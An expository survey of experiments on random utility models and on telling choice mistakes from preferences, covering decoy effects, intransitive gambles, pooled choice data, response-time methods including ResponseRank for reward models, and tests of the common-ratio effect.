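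Simulations can show how an error in the model affects the inferred reward, and which errors distort it most. They can't show how common those errors are among real people, or whether a given departure from the model is a mistake. Going off the road is a mistake for Chan and colleagues' myopic driver because the researchers wrote a reward function that covers the whole trip and then shortened the driver's planning horizon. A real driver who took the same path might have failed to look ahead, or might have cared mostly about the next few seconds. A learner that assumes myopia would infer the same reward function in either case.

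## Laboratory tests of the random utility model

Researchers can test whether real choices fit a random utility model without knowing or assigning anyone's goals. They offer people overlapping menus, count the choices, and check the counts against regularity or the full set of Block-Marschak inequalities. The main difficulty is getting enough data. One person can make only a limited number of choices before getting bored or repeating remembered answers, and pooling many people's choices can hide how each person chooses.

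### The decoy effect

Suppose a store sells a cheap television with a basic picture and an expensive one with a sharp picture, and 40 percent of customers buy the expensive one. The store then adds a third television that costs a little more than the expensive one and has a slightly worse picture, though still a better picture than the cheap one. Hardly anyone buys the third television, but 50 percent of customers now buy the original expensive one. This violates regularity, so no random utility model can produce it.

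Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported this *decoy effect*, also called the attraction effect, in 1982. McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues note in *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly* that the effect was the only evidence against regularity in a 2006 survey of such anomalies, although the survey called it "highly robust".

Later experiments suggested that the effect is less general. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that it appears mainly when numbers describe every feature of the options, and usually disappears when people taste the products or judge quality from a photograph. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn also had trouble producing it in many attempts. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect depends on people noticing that the decoy is worse and not having a strong preference beforehand. The two sides disagree about how common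 the effect is outside the laboratory, but even one reliable case shows that the random utility model does not hold everywhere.

Some effects that researchers discuss alongside the decoy effect don't count against the random utility model. In the similarity effect, a new option takes more choices from an option it resembles than from the others. In the usual form of the compromise effect, a new extreme option turns one of the two original options into the middle one and raises its share relative to the other's. Both effects contradict the Boltzmann rule, which keeps the odds between two options fixed, but a random utility model allows them as long as no original option's absolute share rises.

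The same caution applies to experiments that compare two decoys. The expensive television may have a larger share with a decoy designed to help it than with one designed to help the cheap television. Since both shares may still be lower than its share with no decoy, only a comparison with the original pair tests regularity.

### Intransitive choices between gambles

Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment used five gambles. The first gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance of winning by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents compared with the one before, so the last gave an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The average payoff rose from $1.46 for the first gamble to $1.83 for the last.

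Tversky expected some people to ignore small differences in the chance of winning. They would choose between neighboring gambles by the prize, preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and so on. But they would prefer the last to the first, because the difference in chances between those two is too large to ignore. Tversky picked eight students for the main experiment because they had shown signs of this pattern in a preliminary session, and some of them produced such cycles.

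These cycles violate weak stochastic transitivity, but a random utility model excludes only cycles extreme enough to violate the triangle inequality.

In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober used this distinction to reexamine Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of intransitive choice. They concluded that many of the results were consistent with changing but transitive preferences. They also ran an experiment in which 18 people each made 20 choices between each pair of five gambles similar to Tversky's. When William McCausland and Anthony Marley reanalyzed those choices in 2014, they found evidence worth mentioning against even weak stochastic transitivity for only two of the 18 people.

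So Tversky's gambles, which he designed to produce cycles, provide little evidence against random utility. But people in these experiments chose between only two options at a time, and many violations of the model can appear only when people choose from three or more.

### A test with every menu

McCausland and colleagues therefore used five gambles and all 26 menus of two or more that can be formed from them. The gambles were Tversky's, with the prizes updated to 2014 dollars. The 141 participants, recruited through a mailing list at the University of Missouri, each chose six times from every menu, making 156 choices per person. Another 40 choices among different gambles, mixed in at random, made the repeats harder to recognize. Everyone received $10 and played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

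Some of the 40 extra menus contained a gamble that was clearly the best or clearly the worst. Of the 141 people, 100 never missed the best one or picked the worst one, and only 15 made more than one such error, so most people were paying attention.

The researchers measured the evidence with *Bayes factors*. They began with a probability distribution that allowed every possible set of choice probabilities for a person. About 6 percent of this distribution satisfied all the Block-Marschak inequalities. They then updated it using the person's choices. If the share satisfying the inequalities rose from 6 to 18 percent, the Bayes factor for random utility would be 3, meaning the choices favored random utility over the unrestricted model by 3 to 1.

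The test limits the evidence for random utility but not the evidence against it, because the updated share can't exceed 100 percent but can fall arbitrarily close to zero. The Bayes factor in favor of random utility therefore can't exceed about 17, however many choices the person makes.

| Bayes factor for random utility | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 2.7 to 3.5 | 22 |
| 1 to 2.7 | 93 |
| 1/2.7 to 1 | 17 |
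| 1/20 to 1/2.7 | 5 |
| Below 1/55 | 4 |

The evidence against random utility was strong for four people. Most of the others' choices gave some evidence for it, but too little to support a conclusion about any one of them.

The evidence becomes much stronger when the researchers combine it, because independent Bayes factors multiply. They compared two accounts of the whole group. In the first, nobody's choice probabilities have to satisfy the inequalities. In the second, each person has a probability p of being someone whose choices must satisfy them. If a person's own Bayes factor is B, that person multiplies the odds in favor of the second account by

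p·B + (1 − p).

With p = .9, the average person's choices multiply the odds by only about 1.5, but 1.5¹⁴¹ is about 10²⁵, so the group's choices overwhelmingly favor the second account. The four clear exceptions have little effect on this result, since each multiplies the odds by about .1 instead of by nearly zero. The most plausible values of p run from .8 to .96, so random utility appears to fit a large majority of the group, but not everyone.

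The result did not depend much on which of nine starting distributions the researchers used. When a person's choices were strong evidence against random utility under one, they were also strong evidence against it under the others. But among the choice probabilities that satisfied regularity, about 73 percent also satisfied the remaining inequalities for random utility, both before and after updating on the choices. The choices therefore hardly distinguish random utility from regularity, and most of the evidence for random utility is evidence that people satisfied regularity.

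The experiment is also consistent with the decoy effect. Each of Tversky's gambles has either a better chance of winning or a better prize than each of the others, so none can act as a decoy. The researchers kept the clearly inferior gamble on separate menus.

### What pooling can hide and create

Few experiments collect 156 choices from each person. Researchers more often ask many people a few questions each, then analyze the share who chose each option as if one person had made all the choices. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) shows how this can mislead, using an experiment by John Clithero in which 31 people chose once from every pair of 17 snacks. 84 percent chose KitKat over M&M's, 58 percent chose M&M's over fruit snacks, and 61 percent chose KitKat over fruit snacks.

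If these shares described one Boltzmann-rational person, KitKat should beat fruit snacks by more than it beats M&M's, because fruit snacks are the least popular of the three. KitKat's share against fruit snacks should be above 84 percent, but it was 61 percent.

One explanation is that some comparisons are harder than others. KitKat and M&M's are both chocolate, so people can easily tell which they like more. Chocolate and fruit are harder to compare, so people choose between them less consistently, even if the difference in utility is large.

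People may also simply have different tastes. Si gives a mix of rankings that reproduces the three shares, which for 31 people works out as follows:

| Ranking, best to worst | Number of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 18 |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 7 |
| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 5 |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 1 |

Of these people, 26 prefer KitKat to M&M's, 18 prefer M&M's to fruit snacks, and 19 prefer KitKat to fruit snacks. None of them finds any comparison difficult or chooses inconsistently.

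Hard comparisons can produce shares that violate the triangle inequality, but different tastes alone cannot. Hard comparisons alone cannot explain a cycle in the pooled shares, which different tastes can produce. The snack data contain such a cycle: M&M's beat fruit snacks, fruit snacks beat Reese's, and Reese's beat M&M's, each with 58 percent of the choices.

Si tested whether the pooled shares could come from people with different tastes who each find all comparisons equally easy. Each person may still choose noisily, as long as their own choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. For pairs drawn from up to six options, this model permits exactly the same pooled shares as random utility.

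| Number of snacks in the set | Sets that violate strong transitivity if treated as one person | Sets that hard comparisons alone cannot explain | Sets that different tastes alone cannot explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 4% | 0% |
| 4 | 86% | 13% | 0% |
| 5 | 99% | 26% | 0% |

The model with different tastes fits the data better than the model with hard comparisons, even though it can explain fewer possible results. With five options, it could explain only 4.8 percent of randomly generated sets of shares, while the model with hard comparisons could explain 11.7 percent. The model with different tastes did almost as well on a second dataset, in which people judged which of two distorted images looked more like the original.

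A separate task also provides direct evidence that tastes differed. Clithero asked the same 31 people ten times whether they preferred each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar. For both fruit snacks and M&M's, 26 of them gave the same answer all ten times. Nine of these 26 ranked fruit snacks above the bar and M&M's below it, and six did the opposite. The pooled shares therefore provide no evidence that some comparisons were harder than others, although they may have been.

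Unlike transitivity, regularity always holds in pooled choices if it holds for each individual. If adding z never makes any individual more likely to choose x, it can't raise the average share of x either. *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice* (McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober, 2024) points out that the same is true of all the inequalities of the random utility model. If a population violates one of them, at least one member must violate it too.

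Pooling noisy people's choices can still create a reversal that none of them shows. In an example from Si, one person picks x over y 20 percent of the time, and picks x 30 percent of the time when z is also available, while a second person picks x 70 and 80 percent of the time. On average, x gets 45 percent of the choices without z and 55 percent with it, so the majority choice switches from y to x. Neither person's favorite changes, because the first picks y most often from both menus and the second picks x. The average also violates regularity, but only because each person picks x more often when z is available.

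So we can learn something about individuals even from pooled data on decoys. If 40 percent of customers buy the expensive television without a decoy and 50 percent buy it with one, and the two groups are otherwise alike, the decoy raises the average customer's probability of buying it by 10 points. No one's probability can rise by more than 100 points, so at least a tenth of the customers must violate regularity.

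### Thirty-two kinds of choice

McCausland and colleagues used this property to test random utility on a population. In 2017 they surveyed 1,042 adults in Canada about 32 topics, including pizzas, colors, paintings, hotel rooms and phone plans. Each topic had five options, which form 26 menus of two or more. About 40 people saw each menu, and nobody saw more than one menu on the same topic. This avoids a weakness of the laboratory experiment, where people could learn from earlier menus or repeat a remembered answer.

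The participants seem to have taken the survey seriously. When asked which city was farther north, 32 of 40 correctly chose London over Paris, and 36 of 40 chose Vancouver over Seattle.

For most topics, the choices slightly favored regularity and random utility or were close to neutral. As in the laboratory experiment, the evidence was weak for each topic but much stronger for all 32 together. The results for strong stochastic transitivity were more mixed. Some topics clearly supported it, but there was very strong evidence against it when people chose how to divide a donation among charities. We would expect this if people's tastes differ, because such differences can make the pooled shares violate strong stochastic transitivity but not regularity.

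The survey included some menus designed to produce decoy, similarity and compromise effects, but the researchers left a separate analysis of those menus to later work. It is therefore unclear from the overall result whether the decoys failed or had effects too small to show up.

Even if a random utility model fit the pooled choices well, some individuals could still violate it, because their inconsistent choices can cancel out when pooled, as with the diners who switch between chicken and steak.

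### Indifference and learning

A person who chooses differently the second time may not care which option they get. Davidson and Marschak expected this explanation to make indifference appear everywhere. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) tested this explanation in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* with 308 people in St Andrews, UK, and Bonn, Germany.

Each person saw 15 menus of two, three or four gambles, five times each, without learning the outcome of any choice during the experiment. People could decline to choose, so those who could not compare two gambles did not have to pick one arbitrarily. If the experimenters later drew a menu on which someone had declined, that person had to choose then and lost 50 pence or 50 cents of the prize.

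To allow for indifference, the researchers treated every gamble a person picked from a menu as one of that person's favorites on that menu. They then checked whether a single ranking, with ties allowed, could explain the person's choices across all 15 menus. It could for 80 people, or 26 percent, and 46 of them needed at least one tie. Indifference therefore explains some people's inconsistency, but the choices of the other 74 percent still did not fit a single stable ranking. The method is strict because it treats even one slip in five choices as a tie, which can leave no ranking that fits all the menus.

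People also became more consistent with practice. In the first round of 15 menus, 34 percent of them made choices that fit a single ranking without ties. By the fifth round, 57.5 percent did, and the average time per decision had fallen from 21 seconds to 8. The number of people who chose a gamble that was clearly worse than the alternative fell from 21 to 9. That last change suggests people were making fewer errors, and not just settling on an arbitrary rule to save time.

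In short experiments, some of the variation that a random utility model would attribute to changing tastes may come from people still getting used to the task. Dohmen and Gerasimou suggest that researchers could learn more about preferences from people's later choices.

Only 27 percent of the 308 people satisfied regularity over the whole experiment, compared with the large majority in the Missouri experiment. Much of the gap could be due to chance, since this figure rests on five choices per menu. Suppose a person likes two gambles equally and never wants a third. They pick at random between the first two, five times when only those two are available and five times when all three are. The counts match exactly with probability 252/1,024, or about 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, one of the two gambles is chosen more often from the larger menu, so the observed frequencies violate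 regularity even though the person's true choice probabilities satisfy it.

People who always make the same choice avoid this problem, so they are more likely to pass a test on raw frequencies. This may be why 65 of the 68 people who satisfied regularity and never declined to choose also fit a single ranking with ties. Choice frequencies can't show whether those 65 people's preferences changed or they were indifferent all along.

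Dohmen and Gerasimou tried to separate the two using decision times, assuming that people with clear preferences decide faster. They classified 25 of the 65 people as more likely to have random preferences because their decision times averaged more than 10.67 seconds. That cutoff is the median for only 15 people, whose choices fit a ranking with ties but not random utility, so the classification is a rough guess.

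### How large a violation the tests could detect

A direct test needs a lot of data. Suppose a decoy raises one person's probability of choosing the expensive television from .4 to .5. An experimenter would need about 385 choices from each of the two menus to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level. The Missouri experiment had six choices per menu from each person, and the Canadian survey had about 40 per menu, each from a different person. With 40 choices per menu, the probability would have to rise from .4 to about .7 to give the same chance of detection.

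Analyzing all the menus together helps, especially if a person violates many inequalities at once. Larger menus also help. With only pairs, the highest Bayes factor the Missouri researchers could have found for the triangle inequality was about 2.1, compared with 17 for random utility on all 26 menus. But a modest violation on one or two menus could easily go unnoticed. So although most people were found to fit random utility, many of them could still be somewhat susceptible to decoys.

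Aguiar and colleagues collected far more data for each menu, with 12,297 choices from 2,135 people recruited online. They also varied how hard the options were to understand. People had to solve a simple mental task to work out what each option was, and everyone faced three levels of difficulty with the same options available at each. People could avoid the effort by taking a default option that was worse than the others.

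The researchers rejected random utility when they combined the three difficulty levels. When they tested each level separately, they rejected it only at medium difficulty, the only level with evidence of the attraction effect. As long as they allowed tastes to differ, they did not reject the logit attention model at any level. In that model, people consider only some of the options, and it can fit more patterns than random utility can.

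Random utility fit the choices at both low and high difficulty, but only with different preferences for each. People chose differently when the task was hard, although the options and payments had not changed, so a random utility model would imply that the mental task changed people's tastes. The attention model could fit all three levels with one distribution of preferences, with only attention varying.

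Using that model, and assuming a standard form of risk aversion, the researchers estimated that 4 percent of people may have missed a better option at low difficulty because they didn't consider everything, compared with 17 percent at medium and 24 percent at high. Random utility passed the test at high difficulty, where, by this estimate, people overlooked the most.

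## Experiments that separate mistakes from preferences

If a random utility model fits the choices of people who overlooked a better option, collecting more of the same choices will not reveal the mistake. Some researchers therefore record something besides the choice, such as how long it took or whether the person would change it after a second look. The extra data help only if researchers assume something about how mistakes differ from preferences, and their assumptions have been very different.

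### How long a choice takes

People tend to decide quickly when one option seems much better than the other, and slowly when the two seem close. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, use this pattern to infer preferences. In their model, utilities vary by occasion, the person picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment, and a larger gap always produces a faster choice. The person prefers A to B if A's utility is higher on average.

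Choice frequencies alone can't establish which option is better on average. Suppose a person picks A over B 60 times in 100. If A was better by 1 unit those 60 times and B was better by 2 units the other 40, A's average advantage is .6 − .8 = −.2, so B is better on average. Researchers usually exclude this possibility by assuming that the noise is symmetric, as it is under the Boltzmann rule. But asymmetry can arise naturally. In one of the paper's examples, a person whose attitude to risk varies chooses between $1 for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of $20. They take the dollar 60 percent of the time, but when they want the gamble they may want it a lot, and the gamble's average utility is slightly higher.

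Response times can reveal such an asymmetry. If the choices of B came from larger gaps, they should be the faster ones. Let F_A(t) be the share of A choices that the person makes within t seconds, and define F_B(t) in the same way. The theorem says that the person prefers A on average if

P(A)·F_A(t) ≥ P(B)·F_B(t) for every time t.

In other words, for any time limit, the person has picked A within the limit at least as often as B. For example, a person might pick A six times, after 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds, and B four times, after 2, 3, 4 and 6 seconds. We can pair the fastest choice of B with the fastest choice of A, the second fastest with the second fastest, and so on. In each pair, the choice of A was faster, so the gap in favor of A was larger than the gap in favor of B. The gaps in the two leftover choices of A also favor A, so the average gap must be positive. The argument doesn't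 depend on the shape of the noise or on exactly how time depends on the gap.

Under symmetric noise the condition always holds for the better option, so a researcher who believes in the Boltzmann rule loses nothing by using the condition. The condition can also help when choices form a cycle. If a person usually picks x over y, y over z and z over x, response times can support at most two of these preferences, and if they support two, the third majority choice is misleading.

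Response times can replace the Boltzmann rule in predicting new choices if the noise is symmetric and has the same shape for every pair. If a person picks x over z 80 percent of the time and y over z 70 percent of the time, the Boltzmann rule implies that they will pick x over y 63 percent of the time. The response-time method starts with the time by which the person has made 1/(2 × .7), or 71 percent, of their choices of y over z. If they have made 79 percent of their choices of x over z by that time, the method predicts that they will pick x over y with probability .8 × .79, which is also 63 percent.

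The method depends on larger gaps producing faster choices, but some mistakes are also fast. A person trying to quit smoking may accept a cigarette almost without thinking, and under the theorem that speed would be evidence of a strong preference for smoking. Data on a single pair can't reveal the problem, because Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that any combination of choices and times for one pair fits some version of their model.

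The theorem holds whether the noise in utilities comes from changing tastes or from misperceiving the options. Response times may therefore show that A is better on average without showing whether the person was wrong to pick B when they did.

### Response times in reward models

A rater's choice between two responses from a language model shows which one they prefer, but not by how much. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses how long raters take to choose to estimate the strength of their preferences. Some raters are faster than others, so the method compares times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by one rater. It sorts each group from fastest to slowest and fits scores to the responses so that faster choices tend to have larger differences in score.

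For example, a rater might take 1.2 seconds to choose y over z and 2.3 seconds to choose v over w. One set of scores has a gap of 2 for the first pair and .5 for the second, and another set has these gaps the other way around. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both sets give the two choices a probability of .88 × .62 = .55, so the choices can't favor either set. ResponseRank adds a dummy comparison with a gap of zero and treats the three as a ranking, with the faster choice first and the dummy last. The Boltzmann rule gives the probability of each place in the ranking:

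e² / (e² + e^.5 + 1) × e^.5 / (e^.5 + 1) = .46

With the gaps reversed, the probability is 0.14, so the response times make the first set about three times as likely as the second. If a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

In tests with artificial data, Kaufmann and colleagues matched the performance of the Bradley-Terry model using 61 to 83 percent as much data. The advantage disappeared when they shuffled the response times, which shows it came from the times. But the times were simulated using models in which stronger preferences lead to faster choices. Their experiments with language models used agreement between raters in place of response times. Real raters may answer quickly because a response is short or because they skimmed it, and the method would treat both as strong preferences.

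### When noise looks like a bias

Noise can also mislead researchers who are looking for biases. Suppose a person chooses between 16 francs for certain and an 80 percent chance of 21 francs, then between a 25 percent chance of 16 francs and a 20 percent chance of 21. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so a person who maximizes expected utility should choose the 16 francs in both cases or in neither. Many people take the certain payment in the first pair and the riskier gamble in the second, a pattern called the *common-ratio effect*, which is a version of the Allais paradox. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, with different amounts, 80 percent of people took the certain payment, but 65 percent took the riskier gamble after the chances were scaled down.

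A Boltzmann-rational person with fixed expected utilities can seem to show the same effect. If they prefer the certain payment by 2 units and β = 1, they choose it 88 percent of the time. Dividing the chances by four reduces the difference in expected utility to 0.5, so they choose the safer gamble in the second pair only 62 percent of the time. Their preferences haven't changed, but they make more errors when the difference is smaller.

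Christina McGranaghan and co-authors proposed a test in 2024 that avoids this problem. They asked people what certain payment would be as good as the risky gamble in the first pair, and what prize would make the safer gamble in the second pair as good as the riskier one. Under expected utility, the two answers should be the same. If errors are symmetric, the first answer should be higher about half the time, even when the second is much noisier. They found no systematic common-ratio effect, though individuals differed considerably.

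Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) argue in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that what an Allais test shows depends on the assumed model of noise. In Gul and Pesendorfer's random expected utility, only the utilities of the prizes vary. Dividing the chances of winning by four never changes which gamble is better under the utilities drawn, so the safer option should be equally popular in both pairs. A fall from 88 to 62 percent in the share choosing it is evidence against random expected utility, but Boltzmann-rational people with expected-utility preferences could produce the same fall.

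Echenique and Tserenjigmid consider random expected utility the better version of the theory. When independent noise is added to each gamble, the resulting utilities almost never satisfy expected utility, and the person sometimes picks a gamble that is clearly worse. This objection is serious if the noise represents changing tastes, but less serious if it represents errors, because people do sometimes choose the worse option by mistake. So whether 88 and 62 percent count against expected utility depends on whether the variation comes from taste or error, which we can't tell from the percentages.

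Errors can also bias the valuation test. Suppose a person's utility for money is its square root, and a gamble has a utility of 4, so it is worth $16. If an error of half a unit is equally likely in either direction, they value the gamble at 3.5² = $12.25 or 4.5² = $20.25, for an average of $16.25. When the chances are divided by four, an error of the same size moves the utility of their answer four times as far, to 2 or 6. The answers become 2² = $4 and 6² = $36, which average $20. Comparing the averages would suggest a common-ratio effect where none exists. McGranaghan and co-authors acknowledged that averages can mislead, and counting how often each answer is higher avoids the problem here. But the count can also be biased if the errors in the two answers are related in certain ways.

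Errors in valuation alone can produce a one-sided pattern. In experiments on *preference reversal*, people often choose a safe bet over a risky one but put a higher price on the risky one. Braga considers a 97 percent chance of £8 and a 31 percent chance of £32. An inattentive person who names a random amount between zero and each bet's prize will price the risky bet higher 87.5 percent of the time. Random choices between the bets would split evenly. An experimenter who treats the two tasks as equally noisy could therefore mistake careless pricing for a bias.

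Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend a stricter test of choices as an alternative to valuations. It counts a common-ratio effect only if the majority choice switches from the safer option to the riskier one. Boltzmann errors alone can't produce this switch in one person's choices, because they can lower the safer option's share toward half but not below it. Of 143 earlier studies, 41 percent show the effect by this standard and 7 percent show the reverse. In the choices that McGranaghan and co-authors collected, both figures are 10 percent.

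One reason for the difference may be the choice of gambles. The strict test can detect the effect only when the two options in the first pair are close in value. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a person who overweights certainty and tried 3,645 combinations of prizes and chances. The person's preference switched in only 383 of them, and in all 383 the certain payment was within 20 percent of the gamble's average payoff.

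The stricter test works for one person, but it can fail for a group with mixed tastes. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer the certain payment by 3 units, 40 percent prefer the gamble by 6, and everyone follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. The safer option gets 57 percent of the choices in the first pair and 48 percent in the second, so the majority choice switches even though everyone's preferences satisfy expected utility. When the gaps shrink in the second pair, the larger group makes more errors because its preference is weaker. Most of the 143 studies pooled different people's choices, so their results may partly reflect differences in taste.

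Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, avoid pooling by applying the response-time theorem to each person. They had 115 students in Zurich choose 11 times from each pair. The times revealed a preference in 89 percent of cases. Among people with a revealed preference in both pairs, the results for three versions of the experiment were:

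| Version | Prefer the riskier option to a certain payment | Prefer the riskier option after the chances are scaled down |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9% | 61% |
| Second | 12% | 65% |
| Third | 14% | 52% |

This is good evidence that the common-ratio effect is not just noise, at least for gambles like these. It also gives some reason to doubt the valuation test's assumption that errors are symmetric. With enough data, symmetric noise should always satisfy the theorem's condition. But the condition failed in 23 to 43 percent of cases in three other datasets, although small samples may explain some of the failures.

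The evidence supports the conclusion that the effect is systematic, which is weaker than the paper's claim that it is a true preference. The response-time method separates systematic choices from noise, but it can't distinguish a bias from a preference because a bias is also systematic. A person might quickly and consistently take a certain payment because certainty is appealing, and still regard this as a mistake after thinking it over.

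### Switching on purpose

Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva tested in 2017 whether people vary their choices because they slip or forget. They asked participants to choose between lotteries and repeated some questions three times in a row, having told participants in advance. People who remember their last answer and know the question is the same are unlikely to switch by accident, but 71 percent of participants changed their answer to at least one of these questions.

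That figure alone doesn't rule out slips. Someone who accidentally picks the wrong lottery 5 percent of the time would give mixed answers to about 14 percent of questions asked three times. Over ten questions, about four in five such people would switch at least once. Stronger evidence against slips is that people switched mostly on questions where neither lottery was clearly better, and rarely on easy ones. Slips should have caused switches on the easy questions too.

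Indifference could also explain the switching, so Agranov and Ortoleva let participants pay a small amount to have a coin toss decide, and more than a quarter did so at least once. Someone who was indifferent would not pay. But participants may also have inferred from the repeated questions that the experimenters wanted different answers.

People who randomize on purpose may switch between two lotteries because they can't decide which is better and don't want to commit to either. Their switching is neither a change in taste nor a mistake. Asking raters the same question twice shows how often their answers change, but not whether they changed them on purpose.

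### Letting people revise

Another way to find mistakes is to ask people which rules they want their choices to follow and then show them where they broke those rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University.

The participants first considered six rules from the theory of rational choice. One was transitivity, and another was that a person who picks a lottery from three should still pick it when one of the others is removed. For each rule, they could have their choice determined by the rule or choose for themselves. About 85 percent opted for each rule. To check that people weren't just agreeing with the experimenters or avoiding effort, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. Only about 11 percent accepted these.

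Participants then made 33 choices among lotteries that earlier studies had found likely to make people break the rules. Those who had accepted a rule were no more likely to follow it than those who had not. They broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

Finally, the experimenters showed people each case where their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted. People could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was, and any answer could determine their payment. In 47 percent of conflicts, people changed their choices to fit the rule. They dropped the rule and kept their choices in 13 percent, and left the conflict in place in 37 percent.

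Nielsen and Rehbeck count the 47 percent as mistakes because they assume that people had more information when they revised their choices, so the revised choices better reflect what they want. Chance may account for some of these revisions. If a person made different choices the two times they saw the same pair of lotteries, and then redid both choices by tossing a coin for each, the new choices would match half the time.

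Participants may also have felt pressure to change their choices, even though the instructions favored no particular answer. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that studies of this kind all involve some "education" or "preaching". A participant who has just seen a rule next to their violation of it may feel that consistency is the right answer. In a shorter online version of the experiment, people who scored lower on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to change their choices to fit the rule. They may have had more errors to correct or been easier to persuade.

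In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine later reanalyzed the data and ran a new experiment with 451 people, which focused on the rule about removing an option. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules, but found evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two of them, that rule and transitivity. They found none for the other four, including *independence*, which says that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery should not change which one a person prefers.

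The common-ratio effect violates independence, so this result could mean that many people stand by the choices that produce it. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may instead fail to recognize violations of complicated rules, even when someone points them out. They also found no evidence that people see it as a mistake to pick a lottery that is worse in every respect, though it is hard to believe that people want to do that. A choice that someone declines to revise may therefore still be a mistake.

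### Asking people how sure they are

In 2023, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber measured how much people doubt their own decisions. Participants put a value on a lottery, then said how certain they were that its true value to them lay within a narrow range around their answer. This directly measures whether people know their own utilities, which choice frequencies can't show.

Enke and Graeber found that when people are less sure what a lottery is worth, their valuations respond less to the probability of winning. People tend to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones, which economists usually explain as a preference about risk called *probability weighting*. In Enke and Graeber's account, unsure people compromise between their best assessment and some intermediate value. For example, a person who gives a weight of .6 to the actual probability and .4 to an even chance treats a 10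 percent chance as .6 × .1 + .4 × .5 = 26 percent and a 90 percent chance as 74 percent. A more confident person, who gives a weight of .9 to the actual probability, treats the same chances as 14 and 86 percent.

People who are unsure of their answers might have different tastes from confident people. To address this, Enke and Graeber made some lotteries harder to understand without changing the probabilities or prizes. People became less sure of their answers, and their valuations responded even less to the probabilities. A fixed taste for risk would not explain this, though a dislike of complicated lotteries might.

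Stated confidence can help identify mistakes only when people sense that they may be wrong. Someone who doesn't realize that a random number raised their offer for chocolates may be completely sure of the offer. A low confidence rating is weak evidence that a particular choice is a mistake, since people can doubt answers that are right. An assistant could use the ratings to decide when to ask again, but treating confident choices as correct would preserve the mistakes that people don't notice.

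### Taking away the risk

The clearest way to identify an error is to give people a task with a known right answer. Ryan Oprea did this in 2024 by creating riskless versions of lotteries. Suppose 10 of 100 boxes contain $25 each and the rest are empty. In the lottery, a person receives the contents of one box drawn at random. In the riskless version, which Oprea called a *mirror*, they receive the average of all the boxes, a certain $2.50. Anyone who prefers more money to less should value the mirror at exactly $2.50, whatever they think about risk.

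Oprea found that people valued mirrors in much the same way as lotteries. They overvalued mirrors in which few boxes contained money and undervalued those in which most did. Similar tasks produced what looked like loss aversion, even though nobody could lose anything. People with the most distorted mirror valuations also tended to have the most distorted lottery valuations. Oprea concluded that much of what economists attribute to risk preferences comes from the difficulty of working out what a lottery is worth.

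In a 2025 critique, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and co-authors argued that many participants had misunderstood the task. About three quarters got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among those who made no errors on these questions, typical valuations of mirrors were close to the right amounts, but typical valuations of lotteries still showed the familiar pattern. If the other participants mistook the mirrors for lotteries, they may have priced them according to real preferences about risk. That would also explain why the same people gave distorted answers in both tasks.

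Defenders of Oprea's conclusion can reply that excluding people who got the questions wrong also excludes those who find the task hardest. If difficulty causes the distortions, they should be smaller among the people who remain, especially in mirrors, where the right answer takes only arithmetic. Lotteries could still be difficult for these people, because they must also decide how much they mind the risk. But this doesn't show that the remaining distortions in lotteries are errors.

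The mirrors clearly show that many people can make mistakes that look like risk preferences, but not how much of the behavior in lotteries has the same cause. To infer that, Oprea has to assume that people evaluate mirrors and lotteries in the same way, and the dispute over comprehension is largely about that assumption.

### What each design counts as a mistake

| Extra data | What counts as a mistake | When this may be wrong |
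|---|---|---|
| Response times | Choosing the option with lower average utility | The person picks the worse option quickly out of habit, or their tastes really change |
| Paired valuations | Symmetric errors in the two answers | The errors are lopsided or related to each other |
| Announced repeats | Switching by accident, which should be rare here | People switch because they think the experimenter expects it |
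| Revisions | A choice the person changes to fit a rule they accepted | They feel pressure to be consistent, or don't understand the conflict |
| Stated confidence | A distortion that grows with the person's doubt | The person is sure of a wrong answer |
| Riskless versions | Any valuation other than the known payment | The person misreads the task, or evaluates real lotteries differently |

These designs can give conflicting results for the same choice. Suppose a person who is trying to quit smoking accepts a cigarette quickly and confidently. The short response time suggests a strong preference for smoking, and the stated confidence gives no sign of a mistake. But if the person could revise the choice an hour later, they might refuse the cigarette. Treating that revision as a correction assumes that the later judgment should count for more.

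Response times are the easiest of these data for a value learner to collect, and they can help it estimate how strong a preference is. Revisions are harder to collect, but they are the only data here in which people say which of their choices they would take back.

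## Evidence from the comparisons used to train language models

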